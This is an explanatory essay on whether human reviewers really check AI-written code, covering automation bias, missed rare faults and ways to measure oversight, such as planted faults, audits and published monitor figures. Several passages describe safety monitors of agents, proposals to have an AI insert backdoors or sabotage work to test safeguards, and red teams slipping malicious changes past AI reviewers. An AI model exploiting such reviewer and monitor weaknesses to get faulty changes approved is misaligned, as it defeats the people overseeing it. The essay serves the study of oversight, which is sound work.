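*Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked reviewers about their decisions, and they mostly gave reasons for holding back AI-written changes. Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was. Half would put off a very large change that the author hadn't broken into parts.

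Many respondents also matched their effort to the author's. Of the 128 usable answers on this point, 57% linked time spent on feedback to the work the author had visibly put in. One respondent described AI-written code as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in".

These answers are hard to reconcile with the growth in silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied, possibly because the survey recruited heavily from open-source projects, where a volunteer can leave a change waiting for weeks. The survey may also have encouraged respondents to sound strict. They always rated human-written changes before AI-written ones, and the question about AI emphasized the need for a human explanation more strongly. The researchers therefore treat the gaps between the two sets of ratings as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

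Honest reviewers can report how long their queue is, whether a manager counts their merges, whether they skim some changes on purpose and whether they read code without commenting. Their reports are good evidence that these things happen, but reviewers can't say how many faults get through as a result, because they don't know what they missed.

Practitioners also probably underreport automation bias. Someone who relies on a green tick may not notice that they skipped a check, just as some airline pilots remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. Being too busy is easier to notice and less embarrassing to admit. So we should expect practitioners to blame the volume of code even if automation bias caused much of the approval without scrutiny.

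The evidence also depends on which developers are asked. Newman and colleagues chose most of their interviewees for their heavy review loads, and these developers complained that code authors and their agents often failed to deal with comments properly. In the much larger survey, which used a random sample, 24% said that authors' changes failed to address their comments more often than before, but 31% said this happened less often.

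### When several causes combine

A nominal approval isn't enough to show automation bias, because each of the first five rival explanations could produce one in a reviewer who has no special faith in machines. But finding that Owen was overloaded wouldn't rule out automation bias either. The company sets a target, the queue grows, and he has to choose which changes to skim. If he chooses by looking for green ticks, his choices are only as reliable as the tests and the AI review behind them. He might estimate the invoice change's risk at 5% when it is really 25%, and then skim it for a reason that seems sensible to him.

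Unfamiliarity can also make skimming more sensible. Suppose Owen loses touch with the shop's code, so that a careful reading catches only 30% of serious faults, while a skim still catches 15%. He should then spend half of his hour reading one change carefully only if it is more than nine times as likely to have a serious fault as each of the others. Even if he knew that the invoice change had a 25% chance of a serious fault, he would catch more faults on average by skimming all 20 changes. Extra time would help him less than when he knew the code well, and relearning the code would help little with changes he still had only three minutes to read.

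## Where do findings from cockpits and control rooms fail to transfer?

Most of the older evidence on automation bias and out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity comes from people supervising a machine as it runs. A pilot who gets a false fire warning has to decide quickly while the aircraft keeps moving, and three minutes would be a long time to take, whereas Owen's nine files will be the same tomorrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that nearly all the research on human oversight predates agents that work alone for long stretches, and that researchers have rarely tested whether it applies to them.

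The last column of this table gives the likely effect of each difference on nominal approval, compared with what the older research would suggest.

| Cockpit or control room | Code review | Nominal approval |
|---|---|---|
| The process keeps changing | The text stays fixed | Less likely |
| The person has seconds or minutes | The person has hours, if the queue allows | Less likely |
| The person must take over control | The person only has to withhold permission | Less likely |
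| Alarms cover defined conditions | The reviewer searches for unknown faults | More likely |
| Mistakes usually show promptly | Faults may surface months later | Probably more likely |
| The automation stays much the same | New models arrive every few months | Unclear |
| Operators need a licence and regular practice | Reviewers need neither | More likely |
| Few defences remain after a mistake | Tests, staged release and rollback remain | More likely, but often less harmful |

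### Rereading, waiting and refusing

A lapse of attention matters less for Owen than for someone watching a gauge, because the code he is reviewing stays where it is. A student in Skitka's simulator who looked away for too long could miss an event for good, but Owen can return to the line that fetches the invoice, search for other places where the shop fetches customers' records, or log in as one customer and try to open another's invoice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between vigilance experiments, where signals come and go, and medical screening, where the image stays until the expert moves on.

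Having hours for a review should also help, if the bookshop lets Owen spend them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a computational pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but not more frequent. If code review is similar, extra time would spare the shop some of its worst mistakes without making Owen less inclined to rely on the AI reviewer.

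A pilot who distrusts the autopilot has to fly the aircraft, but if Owen distrusts the AI's code, he can decline to approve it and the shop keeps running on yesterday's code. He doesn't need to be able to write a better version, so he avoids the problem of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, who turns a control too far. Refusing is also safer for Owen, because customers can wait another day for their old invoices, whereas a pilot can't safely ignore a real fire. The main difficulty is social, because Owen has to give Ruth a reason when he refuses, but nobody asks for one when he approves.

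Programmers sometimes have to take over from the agent. If the invoice feature breaks the shop at two in the morning and the agent can't repair it, Ruth has to quickly fix code she didn't write and knows little about. Research on taking over from automation applies to Ruth's repair, but not to Owen's approval.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has defined

Engineers who design a fire warning decide in advance what counts as a sign of fire. The bookshop has no such warning for the invoice leak because nobody anticipated the fault, and anyone who had could have written a test for it. Without a warning, Owen has to look for anything that might be wrong.

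People miss more targets when they search for a broad category than when they search for specific objects. In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, a study of why radiologists overlook unexpected findings, people searched for both kinds of target. When the two kinds were equally common, they missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the broadly defined targets. When the broadly defined targets were rarer, they missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific objects. Serious faults in code are rare and loosely defined, so reviewers probably miss them more often than operators miss alarms.

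Pilots also tend to find out about their mistakes sooner. Owen may not hear about the leak for months, if ever, and a reviewer who never hears about missed faults has little reason to slow down. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) notes that baggage screeners and radiologists also can't know when or how often they have missed something.

Nuclear operators train on simulated emergencies, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a database of their training scenarios in its research. Owen needs no licence to review code and isn't required to practise finding faults. He reviews real changes all week, which is more practice than an operator gets with real emergencies. But most of the changes are sound, and nobody shows him the faults he missed in the others.

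### New models and second chances

In the 1993 experiments on complacency, people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that likewise found more automation-bias errors across studies when the automation was constantly accurate. A new coding model every few months might therefore keep reviewers alert.

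But the participants in 1993 worked with automation that alternated between much better and much worse performance every ten minutes. If a new model produces serious faults in 1% of changes instead of 2%, Owen may not notice any difference. A new model can also make his experience less useful. If he has learned that the old model's code often failed to handle empty lists, he may keep looking for that mistake after the new model has stopped making it and started making others. Overall, a new model could increase or decrease nominal approval.

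After approving a change, a software company has safeguards that an airline lacks. It can release the change to a few customers first, watch for errors, and restore the previous version if they appear. This reduces the expected loss from a missed fault, so fewer changes deserve a careful reading. More approvals will therefore be nominal, and many of those will be reasonable.

These defences work only if somebody notices the fault in time, so nominal approval does most harm when a fault is silent and its effects are permanent. The invoice feature would pass through a staged release without an error, because it works for every honest customer. Restoring the old version would stop further leaks, but strangers would still have the addresses they had already read.

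### Which results to borrow

Takeover times have no bearing on approvals, because the approver doesn't take over anything. Error rates from simulators shouldn't be used as estimates for code review either. Skitka's students followed 65% of an aid's wrong instructions while also steering with a joystick, and the aid failed on 12 of every 100 events. Owen has more time and nothing to steer, which should lower the figure, but the faults in the code he reviews are rarer and harder to define, which should raise it. Research on alarm design depends on designers being able to list the conditions that deserve an alarm. Some of its lessons about false alarms may apply to an AI reviewer's comments, but they can't help with faults the AI reviewer doesn't comment on.

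The tendency to check less after a long run of good results is more likely to carry over to code review. It can arise wherever checking takes effort and seldom finds anything, even without a live process to monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Reading 240 lines to confirm that a routine feature is fine takes a lot of effort and has no obvious reward.

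A second person should also add less than expected when both people rely on the same tools. Claims about the effects of passive processing depend least on evidence from cockpits and control rooms, because experiments have already found these effects in programmers.

Early evidence from medicine also suggests that experienced professionals can lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, compared with 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and a colonoscopy is a live procedure that requires manual skill. Still, the study provides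 evidence about experts whose work changed, and research on programmers doesn't yet have evidence of that kind.

### People who inspect and seldom find anything

A baggage screener or a radiologist examines something that stays still and decides whether to let it through. Owen's work is therefore closer to inspection than to flying, and inspection has a problem that occurs even without automation.

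In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" learn to stop searching sooner. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of disease.

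In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people who missed rare targets had noticed them but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds in 1,400 pictures, and let half of the participants reverse their previous answer. Among those who couldn't, misses rose from 10% when half of the pictures contained a tool to 31% when only 2% did. Among those who could, misses rose from 4% to 10%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

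The effect would matter little for code review if habit explained all of it, because people in this experiment took less than three seconds per picture, while Owen has longer to think and can withdraw his approval before Ruth merges the change. But radiologists also take longer, and they seem to miss rare targets too.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists. They spread the additions over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers there, compared with 30% in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

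The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients, but they knew the later laboratory session was an experiment and may have tried harder there. The study is especially relevant to code review because it measured experts doing their ordinary job, on cases whose answers the researchers already knew.

#### Seeing less or wanting more evidence

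A person can miss a target because they can't distinguish it from harmless things (low sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before they report it (a strict criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people wanted more evidence when targets were rare, with an average shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in criterion, so the true average may be lower.

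Sensitivity is usually calculated as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the laboratory, the radiologists that Evans and colleagues studied caught 88% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8. In the clinic they caught 70% and wrongly flagged 20%, which gives about 1.4. So they may have searched less well in the clinic as well as wanting more evidence, but a drop of this size could be chance when it rests on 50 cancers.

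If Owen notices that the invoice line mentions no customer but decides it's probably fine, his criterion is too high. If the line doesn't look odd to him at all, his sensitivity is too low, which is what unfamiliarity would cause. Rarity could raise his criterion even if he had no particular trust in machines, and it would do the same with code from an excellent human programmer. It is therefore another alternative to automation bias as an explanation.

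Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how large the effect is in workplaces where such feedback is rare. The lack of feedback in code review may be less harmful than it appears, unless Owen takes every evening without problems after a merge as proof that he was right.

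Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the pictures and, as their title states, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Both explanations could apply to a reviewer with a long queue of clean changes.

#### What happens as the agents improve?

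Any one kind of fault is rarer than faults in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if 2% of the bookshop's changes have a serious fault, Owen may see a missing ownership check only once in several years.

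A better agent could lower the share of faulty changes that Owen catches and still reduce the number that reach customers. Suppose seriously faulty changes fall from 20 a year to two, and the share he catches falls from 50% to 20%. The number that reach customers would fall from ten a year to an average of 1.6, although more of his approvals would be nominal. Customers would benefit, but the shop would have a poor basis for telling a regulator that human review guards against the agent's mistakes.

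Adding a second inspector may not solve the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of pictures with many targets, combined with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and these also caused more false alarms. Because the pairs searched together, the result doesn't rule out a benefit from two people working separately.

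### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

Inspectors increasingly work with AI as well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The categories come from a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

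| Experience | Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, inexperienced radiologists rated about two correctly on average, and very experienced radiologists rated between five and six correctly. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society that published the study, adds that average reading times fell during the experiment. Practice could explain this drop as well as growing trust in the AI.

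These drops are too large to use as an estimate for everyday work. The researchers invented the suggestions, made 30% of those in the main set wrong, and used no cases where a mistake could hurt a patient. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

Owen's AI reviewer failed to mention the access check, rather than giving wrong advice about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a closer parallel, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the best evidence here that experts can be less likely to find a problem when an AI fails to flag it.

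AI can still improve the overall result. The same review describes MASAI, a randomised trial with more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each mammogram. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). Even if readers do badly on the cancers an AI misses, they may find more cancers in total if the AI misses few enough.

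#### Where inspection differs from code review

A radiologist can check an AI's reading of a mammogram against the image, which the AI didn't create. The bookshop's agent wrote the code, the tests and the description, so one misunderstanding can affect everything on Owen's screen. Because he has less independent evidence than a radiologist, nominal approval is more likely than the medical studies suggest. He also has to look for many kinds of fault, while a breast-screening reader looks mainly for one disease.

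Other differences help him. He can run the code, change it to see what happens, or ask Ruth what she wanted. He can also tolerate more false alarms, because an unnecessary question takes Ruth a few minutes, while an unnecessary recall can mean further tests and weeks of worry for a healthy woman. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask about anything that looks slightly odd, even if they expect most of it to be harmless.

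### Do experts everywhere have the same limits?

Someone could object that these differences hardly matter, because experts in every field come to rely on a source that is usually right and overlook what they rarely see. If so, the cockpit findings also apply to code review, and we don't need a special theory for it.

There is good evidence for part of this. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when given wrong suggestions, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how rarity affected them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that the problem is relying on advice in general. It also fits the author-label experiments with code,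 which found little favouritism towards AI.

But the amount of harm varies a lot between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no automation bias, and in all four, experts did tasks that suited their work. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. Many of the studies with clearer effects paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

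Experience can also affect automation bias within one profession. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly flagged cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so these results don't show that experts are immune.

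Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews, whose awareness rose with more automation, is a harder case for the objection. The result is evidence against the claim that automation always reduces experts' awareness. But the crews faced a stuck valve rather than faulty automation, so the study didn't test whether experts rely too much on a source that is wrong.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the existing performance data are suitable for designing complex workplaces. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers can define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition.

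Under this definition, the agent's invoice code would plainly be an automation failure if Ruth had told it that invoices must stay private. If she never mentioned privacy, the agent arguably did what she asked, and the failure began with her instruction. Owen would need to catch the fault either way, but only the first case clearly matches the laboratory experiments in which the automation breaks down.

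Experts can therefore rely too much on advice, as the objection says, but the effect is not the same everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Owen might resist a misleading AI review in a part of the shop's code he has maintained for years, but follow one in a part he has never touched.

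## How can one tell whether an approval was real oversight?

Because automation bias varies so much with the task and the person, the bookshop can't estimate Owen's detection rate from someone else's experiment. It has to measure how he handles its own changes, then work out how much safer a change is once he has approved it.

### What an approval adds

Suppose 5% of the changes that the shop's agents propose have a serious fault. Owen blocks 60% of the faulty changes and, because he is cautious, 10% of the sound ones. His colleague Nadia blocks 10% of the faulty changes and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound, so each of them would approve the following:

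| | Owen | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes approved | 20 | 45 |
| Sound changes approved | 855 | 931 |
| All approvals | 875 | 976 |
| Chance that an approved change is faulty | 2.3% | 4.6% |

Before review, each change had a 5% chance of containing a serious fault. Owen's approval more than halves that chance, while Nadia's hardly affects it.

The last row is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence. Let *p* be the share of changes that are faulty, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of sound changes that the reviewer blocks. Then

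chance of a fault after approval = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

For Owen, this is 0.02 (0.05 × 0.4) divided by 0.875 (0.02 + 0.95 × 0.9), or 2.3%. For Nadia, it is 0.045 divided by 0.976, or 4.6%.

In terms of odds, the same rule is that an approval multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*), which is 0.44 for Owen and 0.92 for Nadia. For someone who approves everything it is 1, so the approval provides no evidence. It is also 1 for someone who blocks every eighth change without reading any, although that person blocks the same number of changes as Owen.

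If a better agent produced serious faults in only 0.5% of changes, about 0.46% of the changes Nadia approved would have serious faults. The changes she approved would be much safer than the ones Owen approves now, even though her approval would have contributed almost nothing.

### Why the easy measures fall short

The shop can estimate *f* by having someone recheck the changes Owen refused. It doesn't know which of his approvals were mistakes, so it can't estimate *d* from them.

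A 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer if 3% of changes were faulty, or from a careless reviewer who refused a few changes over variable names, which is an easy way to look strict. If managers reward the number of approvals instead, developers can raise it by splitting their work into more pull requests.

Comments are just as easy to produce. If every approval required a written comment, approvals that are now silent would immediately look like substantive reviews, even though Owen could have an AI write his comments.

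Review time is slightly better evidence, since a reviewer who spends eight seconds on nine files can't have read them. But he can leave the page open while he does something else. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen and record how long people spend reviewing AI output. This would be harder to fool than a timer on a web page. They acknowledge that it can't measure mental effort or thinking done away from the screen.

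Bodkin and colleagues also suggest checking people's conversations with their agents for signs that they specified the work precisely, asked probing questions and inspected the results. They would use these signs only to decide whose work to examine more closely. They warn that neither stable nor falling numbers show whether people still understand the code. Deciding whose work to examine seems the right use for all of these measures. If Owen's reading time and comments both halve within a month, someone should use other evidence to find out why.

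### Planting faults

The shop could take 40 correct changes, put a known fault in each, and send them to Owen along with his ordinary work. A safeguard would keep these changes from being merged even if he approved them.

If he blocks 10 of the 40 seeded faults, his estimated detection rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. If 5% of changes are faulty and he blocks 2% of sound ones, a change he approves has a 3.9% chance of being faulty, with a range of 3.1% to 4.4% across that interval. So even a small test can show that his approval doesn't make a change safe. Measuring his detection rate to within five percentage points would take about 290 seeded changes, more than a quarter of the number the shop handles in a year. A small company would have to pool its reviewers' results, so it couldn't compare individual reviewers.

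Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for many years. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied the resulting data in 2005 and advised judging a screener only on results pooled from many of these images. They also recommended a large library of pictures that resemble the threats screeners must find.

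Such a library is harder to build for code. An airport can insert the same picture of a gun into scans of thousands of bags, but a planted fault has to fit the change around it, and once Owen has seen one missing ownership check, he will look for the next. The detection rate also depends largely on which faults are chosen. A company could raise its rate by planting passwords in plain view, so the faults should come from someone with no stake in the result, or from past faults that reached customers.

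Forty careful readings would take Owen about 20 hours, and somebody has to write the faults and keep them out of the shop. Seeding faults might also make Owen do better during the test, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If the shop normally has 20 serious faults in 1,000 changes, adding 40 would triple the number. Evans and colleagues limited this problem in their mammography study by spreading the extra cases over nine months. A company could also keep planting faults permanently, in which case any improvement would be real.

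Reviewers need to agree beforehand to being tested with deliberately flawed changes, but they do not need to know which changes are tests. In 2021 a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there tested reviewers this way without asking them.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic has run a large test of this kind on a smaller sort of approval, permission to run a single command. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for this permission by default before running commands that could cause damage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one of the permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in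 place of the real one.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check was equally good throughout. Some of that drop may occur because people who click quickly see more prompts and are therefore more likely to reach 50 in a session.

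In everyday use, people approve 97% of these prompts, nearly all of which are presumably safe. By a rough estimate, then, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by about 11% (0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89). This estimate combines data from paid testers and real users, and real users may be more careful because their own files are at risk.

This experiment is the best direct evidence that people using coding agents give many nominal approvals, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous and made them obvious. It doesn't provide a detection rate for pull requests, because reviewers open those in order to judge them, whereas permission prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task, dozens of times a day. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check that performed better in the comparison. The experiment can't separate automation bias from fatigue with prompts, since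 nobody tested how people respond to equally frequent requests from a human colleague.

Companies can also test the automated parts of their oversight by planting problems for them to catch. Chan and colleagues propose that a company tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert a backdoor into the code, in a copy of the company's working environment, and report the percentage of attempts that the company's safeguards catch. Clinton says that Anthropic's security team tries to get malicious changes past the company's AI reviewers, but doesn't say how often the team succeeds.

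### Tracing the faults that got through

A company that doesn't want to plant faults can study real ones instead, in what Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. The company randomly samples AI-written pull requests and records what kind of human review each one had, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects discovered since. For each defect, it notes the severity and whether someone found it during review, between review and release, or after release.

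The company can then compare defects across levels of review. If AI-written changes that people only glanced at have no more defects than those they read closely, close reading may not be achieving much. If defects rise overall, the researchers would take it as a sign of a growing "oversight gap", their term for the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets.

But the comparison can mislead because reviewers read risky changes more closely. Payment code could have more defects than code that sets button colours despite closer review, so the company would have to compare changes of similar risk.

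Defects that nobody finds are also missing from the data, which makes reviewers look better than they are. Suppose 20 of the bookshop's changes are faulty, Owen catches ten, and the shop later notices two of the ten he missed. His recorded detection rate would be 10 out of 12, or 83%, when the true rate is 50%. If he became careless and caught only five, the shop would notice about three of the 15 he missed, and his recorded rate would fall to 63%. The recorded rate would at least move in the right direction, and more noticeably than the shop's count of reverts.

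Chan and colleagues add that tests and monitoring may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones, because people designed them with human mistakes in mind. They rate this measure as the most laborious of their oversight measures, partly because much code now mixes human and AI work and someone has to track which is which. They also expect companies to be reluctant to publish the results, which could expose oversight failures.

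Looking back in this way, Clinton reports that the automated reviews Anthropic has since introduced would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a good reason to have them, but it is not a fair comparison with human reviewers. Every bug in the sample had already got past whatever review was in place at the time, so the sample leaves out the bugs that people caught and an AI might have missed.

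### Asking people to explain the work

Seeded faults and retrospectives measure whether people catch errors. To test whether people also understand what they are approving, Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit". They designed it for companies building the most advanced AI, where a flaw in the code could affect the training of the next model.

External auditors with deep technical knowledge would work inside the company for months. They would choose a piece of work to audit, such as a change to how a model is trained, which might include hundreds of pull requests. They would study the code and its history before telling the people responsible about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, those people would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to navigate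 the code, but not to produce answers.

The group has to understand the work collectively, so different members can answer different questions. Together, they need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap in understanding would be enough for a failure. The company would then have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the people responsible can show that they understand it. They could appeal to a review board, but the pause would continue during the appeal. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

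Passing the audit is weak evidence that the code is sound, because the audit measures understanding, and a team can understand a flaw without fixing it. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because its members know exactly what they put off. An auditor's questions might well lead Ruth to discover the invoice fault during the audit. The audit doesn't test Owen, however, because the paper assigns responsibility to whoever directed the work and accepted its results.

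#### How many audits are enough?

If 10% of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find no failures is 0.9 to the power of *n*. It therefore takes 22 audits to have at least a 90% chance of finding a failure. It would take nine if the failure rate were 25%, and 45 if it were 5%.

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every case of inadequate understanding. If they recognised only 70% of cases, 22 audits would have about an 80% chance of finding one, and it would take 32 audits to reach 90%. Even with perfect auditors, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13% after 22 passes in a row (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

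No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. That is about 52 hours per audit, which is practical for a major training run but excessive for the bookshop's invoices. They would consider the rubric clear if two auditors, grading separately, agreed at least 90% of the time.

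The researchers acknowledge that if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot would not show whether the staff understand their work or the audit is bad at exposing ignorance. One way to find out would be to give the same people seeded faults and see whether those with better grades catch more of them. The researchers also expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully, though the experiments on accountability had mixed results.

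### What the laboratories publish

Two leading AI companies now publish figures on how AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 before they took effect. Other monitors review what agents have already done and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a person.

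By these figures, the monitor blocked over 20,000 decisions in a month, and people see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Neither number is a detection rate. 杨 points out in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that the share of decisions the monitor blocked is not the share that were wrong or dangerous. A low share of blocked decisions could mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of it, just as a high approval rate could mean good code or a careless reviewer. Planting some dangerous decisions would help distinguish these possibilities.

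OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is mostly about how much work the agents do. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. OpenAI also counts how often people intervene. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The intervention figure is the most informative of OpenAI's figures about oversight, because an intervention shows that somebody was following the work. But Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't distinguish someone who read the code and found an error from someone who saw the program crash and told the agent to try again. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may be the ones where human judgement matters most.

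Neither company's measurements include how often reviewers stop faulty pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public information about the automation of AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

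Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor figures like these. A study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows what the public might learn from such an arrangement. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted evidence.

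Detection rates might be easier to release, since a competitor would learn nothing about how to train a model from knowing that reviewers caught 10 of 40 planted faults. The figure could embarrass the company, though. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive measures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry.

### What makes reviewers catch more?

Researchers have measured the effects of a few remedies, mostly on code that people wrote or in tasks other than code review.

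Smaller changes should help, because attention fades towards the end of a long change. In a 2022 experiment on file order by Fregnan and colleagues, the odds of finding one planted defect were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. The position of a second defect made no difference. The first result suggests splitting up large changes, or at least putting the riskiest file first, but the experiment didn't directly test the size of changes. Splitting a change also doesn't reduce the number of lines reviewers have to read.

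Telling reviewers what to look for had a much larger effect. In an experiment with 150 participants, also from 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues found that asking people to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a planted vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change. The bookshop could therefore add a one-line request to focus on security to any change that touches customers' records. It is unclear whether the request would still work on the two-hundredth change, because each participant's session was short.

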